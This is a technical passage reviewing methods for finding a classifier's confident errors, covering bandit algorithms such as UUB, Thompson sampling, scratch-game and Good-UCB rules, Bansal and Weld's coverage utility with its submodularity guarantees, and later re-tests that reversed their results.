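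The size of the advantage is hard to judge because the results appear only as curves of cumulative regret. On the images, every query counts the same, so the gap between two curves equals the difference in the number of errors found. But calculating how many errors each method found also requires the ideal policy's total, which Lakkaraju and colleagues do not report. On the text datasets, the gap depends on both the errors found and the lengths of the texts queried. A reader cannot tell from the curves whether UUB found, say, 30% or 80% of the errors in a pool, or how many fewer queries it needed than random sampling.

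### Contradict the Machine

Vandenhof and Law changed both the arms and the task of the person who answers. The arms in *Contradict the Machine* are the decision rules described earlier. At each step, a bandit picks a rule, and a crowd worker sees the rule together with a random input from the pool that fits it. The worker has three options:

- If the classifier's label is wrong, the worker reports the input as a confident error.
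- If the label is right, the worker tries to edit the text so that it belongs to another class but still fits the rule.
- If no such edit seems possible, the worker rejects the input.

An edited text counts as a discovery if the classifier still assigns it to the critical class with high confidence. Each discovery earns one point, minus a fixed penalty for the action the worker took.

The bandit chooses rules by Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933. It uses a probability distribution over each arm's success rate instead of a bonus. At each step, it draws one random value from every arm's distribution and chooses the arm with the highest value. An arm with few trials has a wide distribution, so its value is sometimes the highest and it gets another try.

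The beta distribution is the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes. If every success rate seems equally likely at the start, an arm with s successes and f failures has the distribution Beta(s + 1, f + 1). Suppose one rule has led to 3 discoveries in 4 tries and another to none in 1. Their distributions are Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 0.67, and Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 0.33. Thompson sampling would choose the second rule with probability 1/7. Vandenhof and Law keep two such distributions for each rule, one for the chance that an input is already an error and one for the chance that an edited input becomes one. They also track how often workers reject inputs.

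They tested the method on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, with three sets of texts: 10,000 movie reviews, 500,000 food reviews and 5,000 text messages, some of them spam. The classifier was a logistic regression on the words of each text. To make sure it made confident errors, they clustered the training data and deleted one cluster. Their main baseline was UUB, and they did not compare the method with random sampling from the pool.

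Total utility was 67.5% higher than UUB's on the movie reviews, 32.1% higher on the food reviews and 68.5% higher on the text messages. But a version that picked rules at random did about as well as the one with the bandit, so choosing promising rules contributed little to the gain, which must have come mostly from the workers. Their edits accounted for a substantial share of the discoveries, and UUB has no way to make such edits. When UUB queries an input that the classifier got right, it finds no error, whereas a worker in *Contradict the Machine* can edit the same input so that the classifier gets it wrong.

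Editing also narrows the differences between rules that a bandit can exploit. Suppose 30% of the inputs under one rule are errors and 5% under another, and workers edit 60% of the remaining inputs into errors. The two rules then lead to discoveries on 72% and 62% of queries. The ratio between them has fallen from 6 to about 1.2, so choosing the wrong rule loses few discoveries. The result is therefore only weak evidence against bandits in a search where people only label inputs, because a query to a region without errors then finds nothing.

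Errors found in the pool and errors found by editing texts also have different uses. A pool error is an input that the classifier received, while an edited text shows that an error is possible but not that such texts occur in practice.

### Bandits with declining or finite rewards

Since 2017, researchers have developed a theory of rotting bandits, which are bandit problems where an arm's rewards decline with use. In *Rotting Bandits*, Levine, Crammer and Mannor (2017) give the example of an advertisement that loses its effect on people who keep seeing it. They assume that an arm's expected reward depends only on how many times the player has pulled it and never rises with more pulls, and that the noise in each reward is independent of the noise in the others. A player who knew all the expected rewards would always pull the arm whose next expected reward is highest.

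Their algorithm for unknown rewards first pulls every arm M times. After that, it always picks the arm with the highest average over its last M pulls. In one simulation, the first arm's average reward was 0.5 throughout, while the second's was 1 for 7,500 pulls and 0.4 afterwards. Over 30,000 pulls, the algorithm beat each of UCB1, discounted UCB and sliding-window UCB 100 times. Random choice was not among the baselines.

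The assumptions do not fit a finite region. Before the search starts, the first and tenth draws from a region have the same expected reward, so there is no decline to exploit. The rewards are also not independent, because each error found leaves one fewer for later draws. The number of queries is also far too small. With 20 regions, 200 queries and a best region made up entirely of errors, the recommended setting gives M = 9, so the opening round alone would take 180 of the 200 queries.

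Later papers kept the assumption that an arm's expected reward never rises. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) models the expected reward as a function of the number of earlier pulls. *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (2024) allows rotting rewards to stay level or fall. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) covers arms that decline when the player pulls them and arms that decline with time.

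Rotting bandits would suit an extension that Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest, in which errors of one type lose value once the engineers have seen enough examples. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) had already treated the extreme case, in which a player requests items from several sources and gets credit only for interesting items not seen before. Its algorithm, Good-UCB, estimates each source's missing mass, here the probability that the next request brings a new interesting item, and chooses the source with the highest upper bound on that probability. Applying Good-UCB to regions would require a way to decide when two different inputs show the same error.

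The theory that best fits finite regions predates UUB. *A Stochastic Bandit Algorithm for Scratch Games* (2012) introduced a bandit in which each arm is a stack of lottery tickets, and *Exploration and exploitation of scratch games* (Féraud and Urvoy, 2013) developed it further. The player knows how many tickets each stack contains but not how many of them win, and can scratch each ticket only once. This is the search problem that UUB addresses if the tickets are inputs and the winning tickets are errors.

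Their version of UCB uses the plain average, without a discount. For a stack of S tickets with n already scratched, the bonus is

√( (1 − (n − 1)/S) × 2 ln t / n ).

The extra factor falls from 1 towards 0 as the stack runs out. It comes from Serfling's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample drawn without replacement can stray from the average of the whole stack. This limit tightens as the player sees more of the stack. Féraud and Urvoy also point out that exploring a nearly empty stack is worth less because there is little left to win from it.

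UUB changes the bonus in the opposite direction. The table compares both rules with UCB1 after 10 draws from a region, using the same logarithm value for all three.

| Region size | Bonus in UUB | Bonus in the scratch-game rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 inputs | 5% larger | 9% smaller |
| 12 inputs | 57% larger | 50% smaller |

Féraud and Urvoy also adapted Thompson sampling. Their version starts by treating every possible number of winning tickets in a stack as equally likely, and updates the probabilities after each ticket. This is the same reasoning as in the region of 12 inputs above, and again the order of the results does not affect the probabilities.

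They tested the algorithms on 100 simulated stacks with 210,314 tickets, of which 16% were winners. Most stacks were small and a few were very large. The figures below are regret averaged over a whole run, in which the player eventually scratches every ticket. The baselines did not include random choice.

| Algorithm | Standard version | Version for finite stacks |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2,030 | 1,648 |
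| Thompson sampling | 1,381 | 1,354 |

Accounting for the finite stacks reduced UCB's regret by 19% but Thompson sampling's by only 2%. Early in the run, the standard version of Thompson sampling did better, because draws without replacement hardly differ from independent draws while the stacks are full. A search that stops after 20% of the pool spends much of its budget in that early phase, except in small regions that it empties.

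The ranking was different on records of 309 real advertisements, where standard Thompson sampling did about as badly as a random policy and algorithms that make no assumption about how rewards arise did best. Click rates on the advertisements came in bursts, so the order of the rewards mattered. In a search for confident errors, the algorithm picks inputs at random within each region, which rules out such bursts. The simulated stacks are therefore the better guide. Lakkaraju and colleagues did not include either scratch-game algorithm or Thompson sampling among their baselines, so their experiments do not show whether UUB would beat these three algorithms.

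Gaucher (2020), in *Finite Continuum-Armed Bandits*, analysed a search that is closer still, with a pool of N items, each usable once, and a budget of T. Every item has a known feature between 0 and 1, and items with similar features have similar expected rewards. Gaucher's algorithm divides the feature's range into equal intervals, draws once from each and then follows a UCB rule. It uses plain averages and drops empty intervals, so it is essentially UUB without the discount.

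If the budget is a fixed share of the pool, the regret grows roughly as T^(1/3). In the ordinary problem, where the player can repeat the best action forever, it grows roughly as T^(1/2). The finite pool lowers the regret because a slightly inferior interval soon runs out, so a policy can waste only a few queries on it, and because even the ideal policy has to move on to worse items as it uses up the best ones. If the budget covers the whole pool, every policy finds everything and the regret is zero.

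However, the guarantee has little bearing on the early experiments. With a budget of 20%, Gaucher's conditions hold only for pools of more than about 21,000 items, and three of the four datasets had test sets of 12,500 inputs or fewer. The theorem also requires a single feature along which rewards change gradually. With d features, the regret grows roughly as T^(d/(d+2)), which is T^0.83 for ten features. For texts described by hundreds of words, the exponent is close to 1, and the bound no longer guarantees that a search will do much better than random sampling.

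## A utility that rewards distinct error regions

The bandit searches described so far, including UUB, try to find as many confident errors as possible. Leaving aside the cost of labelling, the value of a set of queries Q is simply the number of errors in it:

U(Q) = |S|, where S is the set of errors found among the queries.

Bansal and Weld call this the independent utility, because the value of each error does not depend on the others the search has found. They have three objections to it:

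- A near-duplicate of a known error earns as much as the first error of a new kind.
- Five errors from one corner of an error region earn as much as five spread across it, though only the second set shows how far the region extends.
- An error that resembles almost nothing else in the pool earns as much as one in a dense area, where many future inputs are likely to fall.

A bandit makes the first problem worse, since it keeps returning to the region where errors are most concentrated. Bansal and Weld looked at the first five errors that an optimal bandit policy found in the rebuilt cat and dog photographs, where the errors are cats labelled "dog". Most were mackerel tabbies, which have narrow stripes, near something like a cage. The first five errors from their own search were more varied.

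Five photographs are weak evidence, but a recent experiment measured the same effect. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write questions about photographs that a second model would get wrong. When they rewarded any valid question that drew a wrong answer, 66.7% of the valid questions did. They then scaled the reward by how much a question differed from the most similar earlier failure on the same photograph, and by how rare its opening words were. The failure rate fell to 47.6%, but the number of distinct skills tested rose from 108 to 126. The independent utility would favour the first version, even though that version kept reusing a few templates such as "How many". The baselines included an untrained question writer but not random sampling from a fixed pool. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) likewise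 warns that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more diverse or more severe ones.

### The coverage utility

Bansal and Weld's alternative borrows from the problem of placing sensors. A sensor monitors its surroundings, and they assume that a known error similarly helps a user understand how the classifier behaves on nearby inputs. The coverage utility is

U(Q) = Σₓ s(x) × max_q sim(x, q),

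where the sum runs over every input x in the candidate pool, s(x) is the classifier's confidence in x, and the maximum is over the errors q found so far. Only the most similar error counts for each input. If the search has found no errors, the utility is zero. Similarity falls exponentially with the distance d between two inputs:

sim(x, q) = e^(−d(x, q)/σ).

The width σ controls how far the coverage of an error extends.

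Suppose the pool contains two error regions of ten inputs each, all with a confidence of 0.9. Two different inputs have a similarity of 0.8 if they are in the same region and 0.1 otherwise. An input has a similarity of 1 to itself.

1. The first error found covers itself, nine neighbours and, weakly, the ten inputs in the other region. It is worth 0.9 × (1 + 9 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.1) = 8.28.
2. A second error in the same region improves only the coverage of itself, from 0.8 to 1, so it adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.
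3. If the second error is in the other region instead, its own coverage rises from 0.1 to 1 and that of its nine neighbours from 0.1 to 0.8. It adds 0.9 × (0.9 + 9 × 0.7) = 6.48.

If an input counted as only 0.8 similar to itself, the three values would be 8.1, 0 and 6.3. The independent utility gives one point in each case.

The sum includes inputs that the classifier got right, which can distort the score. In a dense group of 200 inputs, again with a similarity of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9, finding the only error earns 0.9 × (1 + 199 × 0.8), or about 144 points, whereas the first find in an isolated region of ten errors earns about 7. The utility counts the 199 correct predictions as explained by the error, even if the oracle has confirmed many of them as correct. Bansal and Weld acknowledge that correct predictions could help mark the boundary of an error region, but their utility gives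 no credit for finding them.

The utility also gives almost no credit for confirming an error region. One error may be an accident, so a user might want a second or third example before concluding that the classifier has a systematic weakness. The objective in *ProbeLLM* (2026), a method for finding failures of language models, rewards both finding more distinct failure modes and gathering sufficient evidence for each.

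### How σ decides what counts as distinct

The same two regions can count as one kind of error or as twenty, depending on the width σ. In the table, only σ changes, and the distances between the inputs stay fixed.

| Width | First error | Second error, same region | Second error, other region |
|---|---|---|---|
| one tenth of σ | 1.77 | 0.80 | 1.77 |
| σ | 8.28 | 0.18 | 6.48 |
| ten times σ | 15.97 | 0.02 | 1.67 |

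At ten times the original width, the first error gives 89% of the maximum of 18 points, so there is little reason to look for the other region. At one tenth of the original width, a near-duplicate adds almost half as much as an error in a new region. If the width σ shrinks further, each error covers only itself, and the utility becomes the sum of the found errors' own confidences, which is nearly the independent utility again.

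Bansal and Weld do not report the σ they used, so readers cannot tell where on this scale their results lie. They describe their similarity function as Gaussian, but a Gaussian would use the squared distance. Their exponential formula rates near-duplicates as less similar than a Gaussian would. At a distance of 0.2σ, it gives a similarity of 0.82, while a Gaussian of the form e^(−d²/σ²) gives 0.96.

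Later research on active learning chose the width more carefully. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, use the same kind of sum to choose training examples, but weight each input by the model's uncertainty instead of its confidence. With a fixed width, their method did worse than one that ignores uncertainty when there were few labels, and worse than one that uses only uncertainty when there were many. They therefore set the width σ to the smallest distance between any two labelled inputs, so that it shrinks as labels accumulate.

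A search for errors could use that rule to choose its queries. But the rule would be a poor way to compare searches, because each search would label different inputs and so end up with a different σ.

A sharp cut-off, which counts every input within a fixed radius as fully covered and all others as uncovered, can also lead a method to choose a point just outside the radius of an earlier one. This happened with the second point chosen in an example in *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (2024). Similarity that declines gradually with distance gives a method less reason to do this.

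### Diminishing returns

The coverage utility is submodular, which means that an added item is worth no more when the set is already larger. The proof takes one input at a time. Let m be the similarity between an input x and the nearest error found so far, or 0 if there is none. Finding a new error q raises the coverage of x by

max(0, sim(x, q) − m).

If the search has already found more errors, m is the same or higher, so the increase is the same or smaller. Multiplying by the confidence of x and summing over the pool preserves this, because confidences are never negative. A query that finds no error adds nothing in either case. The proof also shows that the utility is monotone, meaning another query never lowers it.

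Even with a complete list of the errors, finding the best set of a given size is hard. With 500 known errors, there are about 10⁶⁹ ways to choose 50. Bansal and Weld prove the difficulty in one line by citing set cover, the problem of deciding whether K sets from a given list can cover all of a list of elements. Set cover becomes a coverage problem if each set is an error, each element is a correctly classified input, and each error is more similar to the elements in its set than to the others. K errors then reach the highest conceivable coverage only if the K sets cover every element. A fast method for finding the best set of errors would therefore also solve set cover quickly, and set cover is NP-hard.

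*Maximizing Submodular Set Functions* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1981) discusses a problem of the same form, in which one chooses where to open K facilities to maximize the profit from supplying a set of clients. Each client is supplied by its best open facility, just as each input is covered by its nearest error. A greedy algorithm, which always adds the facility with the largest gain, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible value.

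Let V be the value of the best set of K errors, and G the value of the greedy set so far. Adding the whole best set to the greedy set would raise the value to at least V, a gain of at least V − G. By diminishing returns, at least one of those K errors would add (V − G)/K or more on its own if added now, and the greedy choice adds at least as much. Each step therefore reduces the gap between G and V by at least 1/K of its current size. After K steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/K)^K × V, which is less than V/e.

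No fast algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the best value on every submodular problem unless P = NP, but the greedy algorithm often does much better on a particular problem. Golovin and Krause (2010) show in *Adaptive Submodularity* that the best set of K items is worth at most the value of the greedy set plus the K largest gains available from adding one more item to it. In the example above, the greedy pair has one error from each region and is worth 14.76, and any further error would add 0.18. The best pair is therefore worth at most 14.76 + 2 × 0.18 = 15.12, so the greedy pair is within 3% of the best.

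In their experiments, Bansal and Weld use the greedy algorithm with full knowledge of the errors as what they call a tractable upper bound. It is not strictly an upper bound, because under the algorithm's guarantee the best set could be worth up to 1.58 times as much as the one it finds.

### Why the guarantee does not cover a real search

In a real search, the errors aren't known in advance, and a query on a correctly classified input adds no utility. Suppose a pool of 1,000 inputs contains one error, with no clue to its location. An algorithm given the location finds the error with its first query, while a search with 50 queries finds it 5% of the time. In a pool of 10,000, the figure drops to 0.5%, so no search can guarantee a fixed percentage of the best possible result for every pool. Bansal and Weld state that their search has no worst-case bound.

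A fairer standard of comparison is the best policy that also has to learn from the oracle's answers. Golovin and Krause worked out when a greedy search comes close to that standard. The searcher needs a probability model of which inputs are errors, and at each step queries the input with the highest expected gain given the answers so far. The search earns at least 63% of the best policy's expected utility if two conditions hold:

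- **Adaptive monotonicity:** the expected gain from a query is never negative, whatever the answers so far.
- **Adaptive submodularity:** the expected gain from querying a given input never rises as more answers come in.

The coverage utility always meets the first condition. Golovin and Krause prove that every monotone submodular utility, including this one, also meets the second when the inputs' labels are independent. But under independence, an answer about one white dog provides no information about the next, whereas searches divide the pool into regions on the assumption that errors occur together.

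The second condition can fail if errors occur together. Suppose that, in the earlier example, there is a 10% chance that all 20 inputs in the two regions are errors, and otherwise none are. Before the first query, an input in the second region has an expected gain of 0.1 × 8.28, or 0.83. If the search then finds an error in the first region, the input in the second region is certain to be an error too, and its expected gain rises to 6.48.

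For another input in the first region, the expected gain falls from 0.83 to 0.18, because the input would add less new coverage, and this outweighs its higher probability of being an error. Violations are therefore most likely where an answer gives information about inputs too far away for the error to cover. This can happen when the search estimates one error rate for a whole k-means cluster much wider than σ.

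*Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (Fujii and Sakaue, 2019) gives a weaker guarantee for such cases. It defines a number γ between 0 and 1 that measures how close a problem is to adaptive submodularity, and shows that the greedy policy achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best policy's expected utility. The guaranteed fraction is 63% for γ = 1, 39% for γ = 0.5 and 10% for γ = 0.1. To use this result, a searcher would need to know enough about how the errors cluster to put a lower bound on γ.

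Without any assumption about the clustering, no useful guarantee is possible. In *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018) proved that when every find counts equally, no polynomial-time policy can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best policy's expected finds. Their proof constructs pools in which a small, hidden group of inputs encodes the location of a large group of targets, so a policy that misses the hidden group has almost no chance of finding the targets.

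Nguyen and Garnett (2022), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, asked whether diminishing returns make the problem easier. In their version, each further find from the same class is worth less, for example when the reward grows with the logarithm of the number found. They proved that the problem remains just as hard. Their proof assumes an unbounded reward, but the coverage utility cannot exceed the sum of the confidences in the pool. Jiang and colleagues' result applies more directly, because with a very small σ the coverage utility is essentially a count of errors.

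Pools with coded locations are contrived, and groups of similar photographs are unlikely to resemble them. The more practical lesson is that a greedy search can skip a query with a low immediate payoff even though it may show where to look next. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (2012) proves that looking more steps ahead can therefore improve the result by any factor.

One way to keep the 63% guarantee is to choose an objective that does not depend on unknown labels. *Spatial Uncertainty Analytics for Budget-Limited Inspection of Hyperspectral Scenes* (Sharma and Motai, 2026) applies this approach to land-cover maps that classifiers produce from aerial images. A drone or ground crew can inspect only a few sites, each covering a small square of the map. Sharma and Motai trained five classifiers and chose the squares that together contained the most disagreement between the classifiers.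 This disagreement is known before the first inspection, so the greedy guarantee holds in full.

On seven maps, 15 sites chosen this way covered 1.7 to 18 times as many errors as the best of the baselines that ignored uncertainty, which included random sampling. However, the guarantee applies to the disagreement covered, not to the errors. If all five classifiers make the same mistake, their disagreement is zero and nothing prompts an inspection. The approach is therefore better suited to known unknowns than to confident errors.

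### The objection to the confidence weights

Bansal and Weld included the confidence weights to encourage the search to find and explain errors where the classifier is confident. Maurer and Bennette object that the formula mostly rewards the confidence of an error's neighbours instead of its own. Consider two groups of ten inputs, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group, and ignore the rest of the pool:

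| Confidence of the error | Confidence of its nine neighbours | Coverage utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.95 | 7.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 5.99 |

The first error barely passes the usual threshold of 0.65, yet it scores 25% higher than the second. A search can therefore score well by collecting low-confidence errors, which are easier to find.

Maurer and Bennette tested this on the four shared datasets, drawing 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs from each and allowing 100 queries per sample. On all four, most-uncertain search typically achieved a higher coverage utility than the coverage-based search, the reverse of what Bansal and Weld had reported. It also found more errors. Maurer and Bennette did not include random sampling as a baseline.

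One defence of the coverage utility is that the neighbours' confidence is what matters to a user. An error at 0.66 surrounded by predictions at 0.95 warns the user about predictions they would otherwise have trusted. This defence depends on the neighbours being likely to be wrong too. A large difference in confidence between similar inputs suggests that the classifier treats them differently, and if so, the error is weak evidence about its neighbours. This is more likely when the search measures similarity from raw pixels while the classifier uses its own features.

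The defender can also point out that the test is as much evidence against the search algorithm as against the utility. If the user wants coverage, it is not a defect that a simple method provides it. A user who considers a confidence of 0.66 too low can raise the threshold to 0.9, which removes such errors from the pool but also removes any errors at 0.85 that are worth finding.

Replacing s(x) × sim(x, q) with s(q) × sim(x, q) would meet the objection more directly, because it weights each error's coverage by that error's confidence. The utility remains monotone and submodular, because Nemhauser and Wolsey's result holds for any non-negative profits. The two errors in the table would then score 5.41 and 7.79, which puts them in the intended order.

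Even so, most-uncertain search would keep most of its advantage. If the classifier is calibrated and errors at confidence 0.65 and 0.95 cover equally many inputs, the expected value of a query is proportional to the error rate times the weight. That is 0.35 × 0.65 at confidence 0.65, which is 4.8 times the 0.05 × 0.95 at confidence 0.95. The weight would have to rise much faster than confidence to offset the difference in error rates.

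## Searching for coverage before the errors are known

An input in a dense part of the candidate pool might add 30 points of coverage if it is an error, but it adds nothing if the classifier was right. Bansal and Weld therefore weight each possible gain by its estimated probability. Their greedy search repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

1. For every input q not yet queried, estimate φ(q), the chance that q is an error.
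2. Calculate how much coverage q would add if it were an error.
3. Multiply the two numbers and query the input with the highest product.
4. Update the estimates for all inputs in the same region as the queried one.

An input with a 10% chance of being an error and a possible gain of 30 points has an expected gain of 3. The search would query it before an input with a 40% chance and a possible gain of 5, whose expected gain is 2.

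Taken literally, the printed algorithm would count the probability φ twice, because it multiplies φ by an expected gain that, according to the accompanying text, already includes φ. The two products would then be 0.3 and 0.8, and the search would start with the input with the smaller possible gain. The steps above count φ once, which fits the stated aim.

The regions are the clusters that k-means forms from confidence and features. All inputs in a region share the evidence from its queries:

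φ(x) = (λ × φ₀(x) + errors found in the region) / (λ + queries made in the region)

Here φ₀ is the prior, the estimate before any queries, and the smoothing weight λ sets how much the prior counts. Suppose an input has a prior of 0.2, λ is 2, and three queries in its region have found two errors. The new estimate is (0.4 + 2) / (2 + 3) = 0.48, compared with a raw error rate of 0.67. The prior has the same effect as two earlier queries that found 0.4 errors in total. Unlike UUB's estimate, this one does not depend on the order of the answers, because it uses only the counts of queries and errors. Bansal and Weld do not report the λ they used.

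This search moves between regions without a bonus for uncertainty, because a find lowers the possible gain from similar inputs and a miss lowers the estimate for the whole region. However, a miss doesn't lower the estimate for near-duplicates of the queried input any more than for the rest of the region. Suppose each input in a dense region would add 30 points if it were an error, and each input elsewhere would add 8, with a prior of 0.2 everywhere and λ = 2. If the dense region contains no errors, the search makes six queries there before it leaves, and all six could be near-duplicates.

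### Uniform and confidence-based priors

Bansal and Weld compared two versions of the search. Greedy-uniform gives every input the same prior, while Greedy-conf derives the prior from the classifier's confidence. Greedy-conf achieved higher coverage on all four datasets.

Greedy-conf uses the confidence as the initial prior, but the paper doesn't specify whether φ₀ is the confidence c or 1 − c. Setting φ₀ to c would treat the classifier's most confident predictions as the most likely to be wrong, so 1 − c is the more natural reading. Maurer and Bennette started their own search from 1 − c.

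The two readings lead to different searches. With 1 − c as the prior, an input at a confidence of 0.65 has a prior of 0.35 and one at 0.95 has a prior of 0.05, so the input at 0.95 is the better choice only if its possible gain is more than seven times as large. If the possible gains are equal and λ is 2, the estimate for the region at 0.65 falls to 0.05 only after 12 misses in a row. The search therefore strongly favours inputs near the threshold. With c as the prior, the search would start at 0.95, but a single miss there would lower the estimate to 0.63 and send the search to the region at 0.65. The high starting estimates would make it try many regions early on.

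On their poster, Maurer and Bennette complain that both the bandit and the coverage-based search favor "safe bets" just above the threshold. A prior of 1 − c would cause this in the coverage-based search.

The 2026 paper *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* tested ways to divide trials of AI agents among 70 airline customer-service scenarios, with failures worth 1 to 5 points depending on their consequences. Its Thompson sampling method used a prior predicted from features such as whether the task involved a payment, and gave that prior a weight of 2. With 50 trials, the method earned 86% of the points an all-knowing policy would earn, compared with 82% without the prior and 24% for random sampling. Most of its advantage over random sampling therefore did not come from the prior. The experiment does not test a search for coverage, because it gave full points for repeated failures of the same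 scenario.

### The 2018 results

For their main comparison, Bansal and Weld limited each test set to 5,000 inputs. They used logistic regression to classify the texts and a small neural network for the photographs. They let UUB choose a region by its usual rule, but then picked the input in that region with the highest expected coverage gain, because this gave UUB its best results. The table shows Greedy-conf's average results.

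| Data | Coverage gain over UUB | Share of the omniscient greedy score |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 24% | 63% |
| Movie reviews | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

Greedy-conf averages 60.9% of the omniscient score over the four datasets. The abstract's phrase "within 60.9% utility" refers to this share, not to a 60.9% shortfall. The paper reports no margins of error for the percentages.

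Comparing methods by coverage puts UUB at a disadvantage because it was not designed to maximize coverage. As Bansal and Weld expected, even most-uncertain search achieved higher coverage than UUB. Greedy-conf also beat most-uncertain search on all four datasets, which is more informative than its win over UUB.

The 60.9% is hard to judge because the baselines did not include random sampling, which might also score above 60% if the similarity width σ is large.

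### A re-test with the opposite result

In Maurer and Bennette's re-test, most-uncertain search achieved higher coverage on all four datasets, which contradicts Bansal and Weld's result. Neither test included random sampling.

Maurer and Bennette blame the utility's confidence weights, but Bansal and Weld used the same weights and found the opposite. Some difference between the experiments must also have played a part, and there are several candidates:

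- **Classifier.** The re-test used a neural network with eight convolutional layers for the photographs, where the original had two. This cannot explain the reversal on the three text datasets, for which both teams used logistic regression on single words.
- **Critical class.** Maurer and Bennette's preprint gives the critical classes as negative movie reviews, negative Amazon reviews and cats, whereas Bansal and Weld searched among predictions of "positive" and "dog". If the preprint is accurate, the two teams looked for different errors in three of the datasets. For the subjectivity sentences, however, both name "objective" as the critical class, and the result reversed there too.
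- **Features.** Both teams compressed the words or pixels before measuring distances. Maurer and Bennette used singular value decomposition, a standard way to reduce many features to a few, and Bansal and Weld do not name their method. Neither team reports σ, so the same two errors may have overlapped heavily in one experiment and hardly at all in the other.
- **Prior.** Maurer and Bennette do not say whether their version of the coverage-based search started from a uniform or a confidence-based prior. A uniform prior would have put it at a disadvantage, since Greedy-uniform did worse in the original tests.
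- **Sampling.** The re-test's samples of 1,000 inputs contain fewer neighbours for each error than the original test sets of 5,000. Take the earlier example of two regions with ten inputs each, where a second error in the same region was worth 2% as much as the first. With two inputs per region, it is worth 10% as much. Thinner samples thus make the utility behave more like a count of errors, which favours most-uncertain search.
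- **Implementation.** The selection rule that Maurer and Bennette print weights the coverage of each input by that input's own chance of being an error. Bansal and Weld weight the whole gain by the chance for the queried input. The difference may be small in practice, because an input and its closest neighbours usually belong to the same region and share similar estimates.

The features, the prior and the sampling are the most likely causes, because each could have affected the results on all four datasets. Running both teams' programs on the same samples would show which of the three matters most.

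Most-uncertain search also has the advantage that confidence is informative before the first query, while the error rate in a region takes several queries to estimate. In the re-test, the classifiers were most overconfident at 0.65 to 0.8 on the two sets of movie sentences, where most-uncertain search begins. Maurer and Bennette report that the classifiers were most overconfident at 0.85 to 1.0 on the Amazon reviews and at 0.75 to 0.95 on the photographs, yet most-uncertain search also won on those two sets. Predictions at high confidence can be more overconfident than those at the threshold and still be wrong less often. A classifier that is right on only 75% of its predictions at 0.95 is overconfident by 20 points and wrong 25% of the time, while a calibrated classifier is wrong 35% of the time at 0.65.

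The re-test is stronger evidence of consistency because it covers 1,000 samples per dataset, whereas Bansal and Weld report results for one test set each. Dong and colleagues later ran a comparison that did include random sampling. They counted the errors that several methods found in the cat and dog photographs, with "dog" as the critical class. The coverage-based search found about as many as most-uncertain search, and both found more than random sampling, UUB and two baselines that used distances from the training data. Dong and colleagues' own method found the most. Their test gives no sign that the coverage-based search finds more errors than a ranking by confidence, though it does not show which of the two achieved higher coverage.

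They also simulated an oracle that makes mistakes. When 30% of its answers were wrong, the coverage-based search found fewer than 200 errors and their own method found about 320. False reports are a particular problem for a coverage utility because the search treats the area around a supposed error as covered and is less likely to query there again. If 10% of the queried inputs are errors and 30% of the answers are wrong, the oracle reports errors on 34% of queries, and only about a fifth of those reports are true. Asking three labellers about each input cut the number of inputs queried to a third, and the methods found fewer errors overall.

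*FALCON-Discover* (2026) sets a clearer standard for such tests. It ranks predictions by combining certainty, local evidence and stability. It also states in advance what would count against the method, including random or raw-confidence rankings that find a comparable share of the confident errors, and gains that disappear when the confidence threshold changes. The coverage-based search has not met the first part of that standard, since most-uncertain search matched or beat it in two of the three comparisons described here.

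### Good-UCB and the chance of a new find

Good-UCB, the algorithm in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice*, gives no credit for repeat discoveries. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier designed it with power grids in mind, where operators have only minutes to find the dangerous faults among perhaps 100,000 possible faults.

Good-UCB estimates the chance of a new find by counting the interesting items that have come up exactly once. If U of these came from a source after n requests, its score is

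U / n + C × √(ln(4t) / n),

where t counts the requests to all sources and C sets the size of the uncertainty bonus. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the estimate U/n while working on the German Enigma ciphers. If most finds have come up only once, there are probably many more to discover. If the same few keep coming up, the source is nearly exhausted.

Suppose 20 queries in region A find ten errors, all of them tabby cats near a cage, while 20 queries in region B find four errors of four different kinds. A bandit that counts errors chooses A, because its error rate is 50% and B's is 20%. Good-UCB gives A an estimate of 0 and B an estimate of 0.2, and because their bonuses are equal, it queries B.

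Good-UCB depends on how the searcher defines a kind of error. If every input counts as its own kind, each error comes up exactly once, U/n is the error rate, and Good-UCB becomes an ordinary UCB rule. Li and colleagues describe suitable ways to define a new failure in their 2026 work on testing AI systems. One counts a failure as new if its similarity to earlier failures falls below a cut-off. Another counts a failure as new if the fixes already made would not prevent it, which suits a developer better than an outsider who cannot change the classifier. Their method requires that recording more failures never turns a known kind back into a new one.

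Switching to Good-UCB would remove the preference for dense areas, the reward for confident neighbours, and any reward for a second example of the same kind. A user who wanted confirmation would therefore have to seek it separately. Because the algorithm draws at random within a region, it would not use distances to choose between inputs there.

The mathematical guarantee needs far more queries than these searches allow. The bound requires about 2,550 requests to a single source before we can be 95% sure that U/n is within 0.1 of the true chance. The analysis also assumes that no interesting item can come from two sources. K-means on confidence can break this assumption by splitting the white dogs across several confidence bands. The algorithm can still handle this case, because it counts an item only if no other source has produced it.

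Simulations gave encouraging results with smaller bonuses than the theory requires. In one, the share of interesting items in seven equally large sources halved from each source to the next, from 51.2% to 0.8%. Good-UCB found more interesting items than uniform sampling, which requests from each source in turn and is close to random sampling when the sources are the same size. For very large sources, the paper's formulas imply that Good-UCB needs at most half as many requests as uniform sampling to reduce the undiscovered interesting items to 0.8% of every source. It would have no advantage if all sources contained the same share of interesting items.

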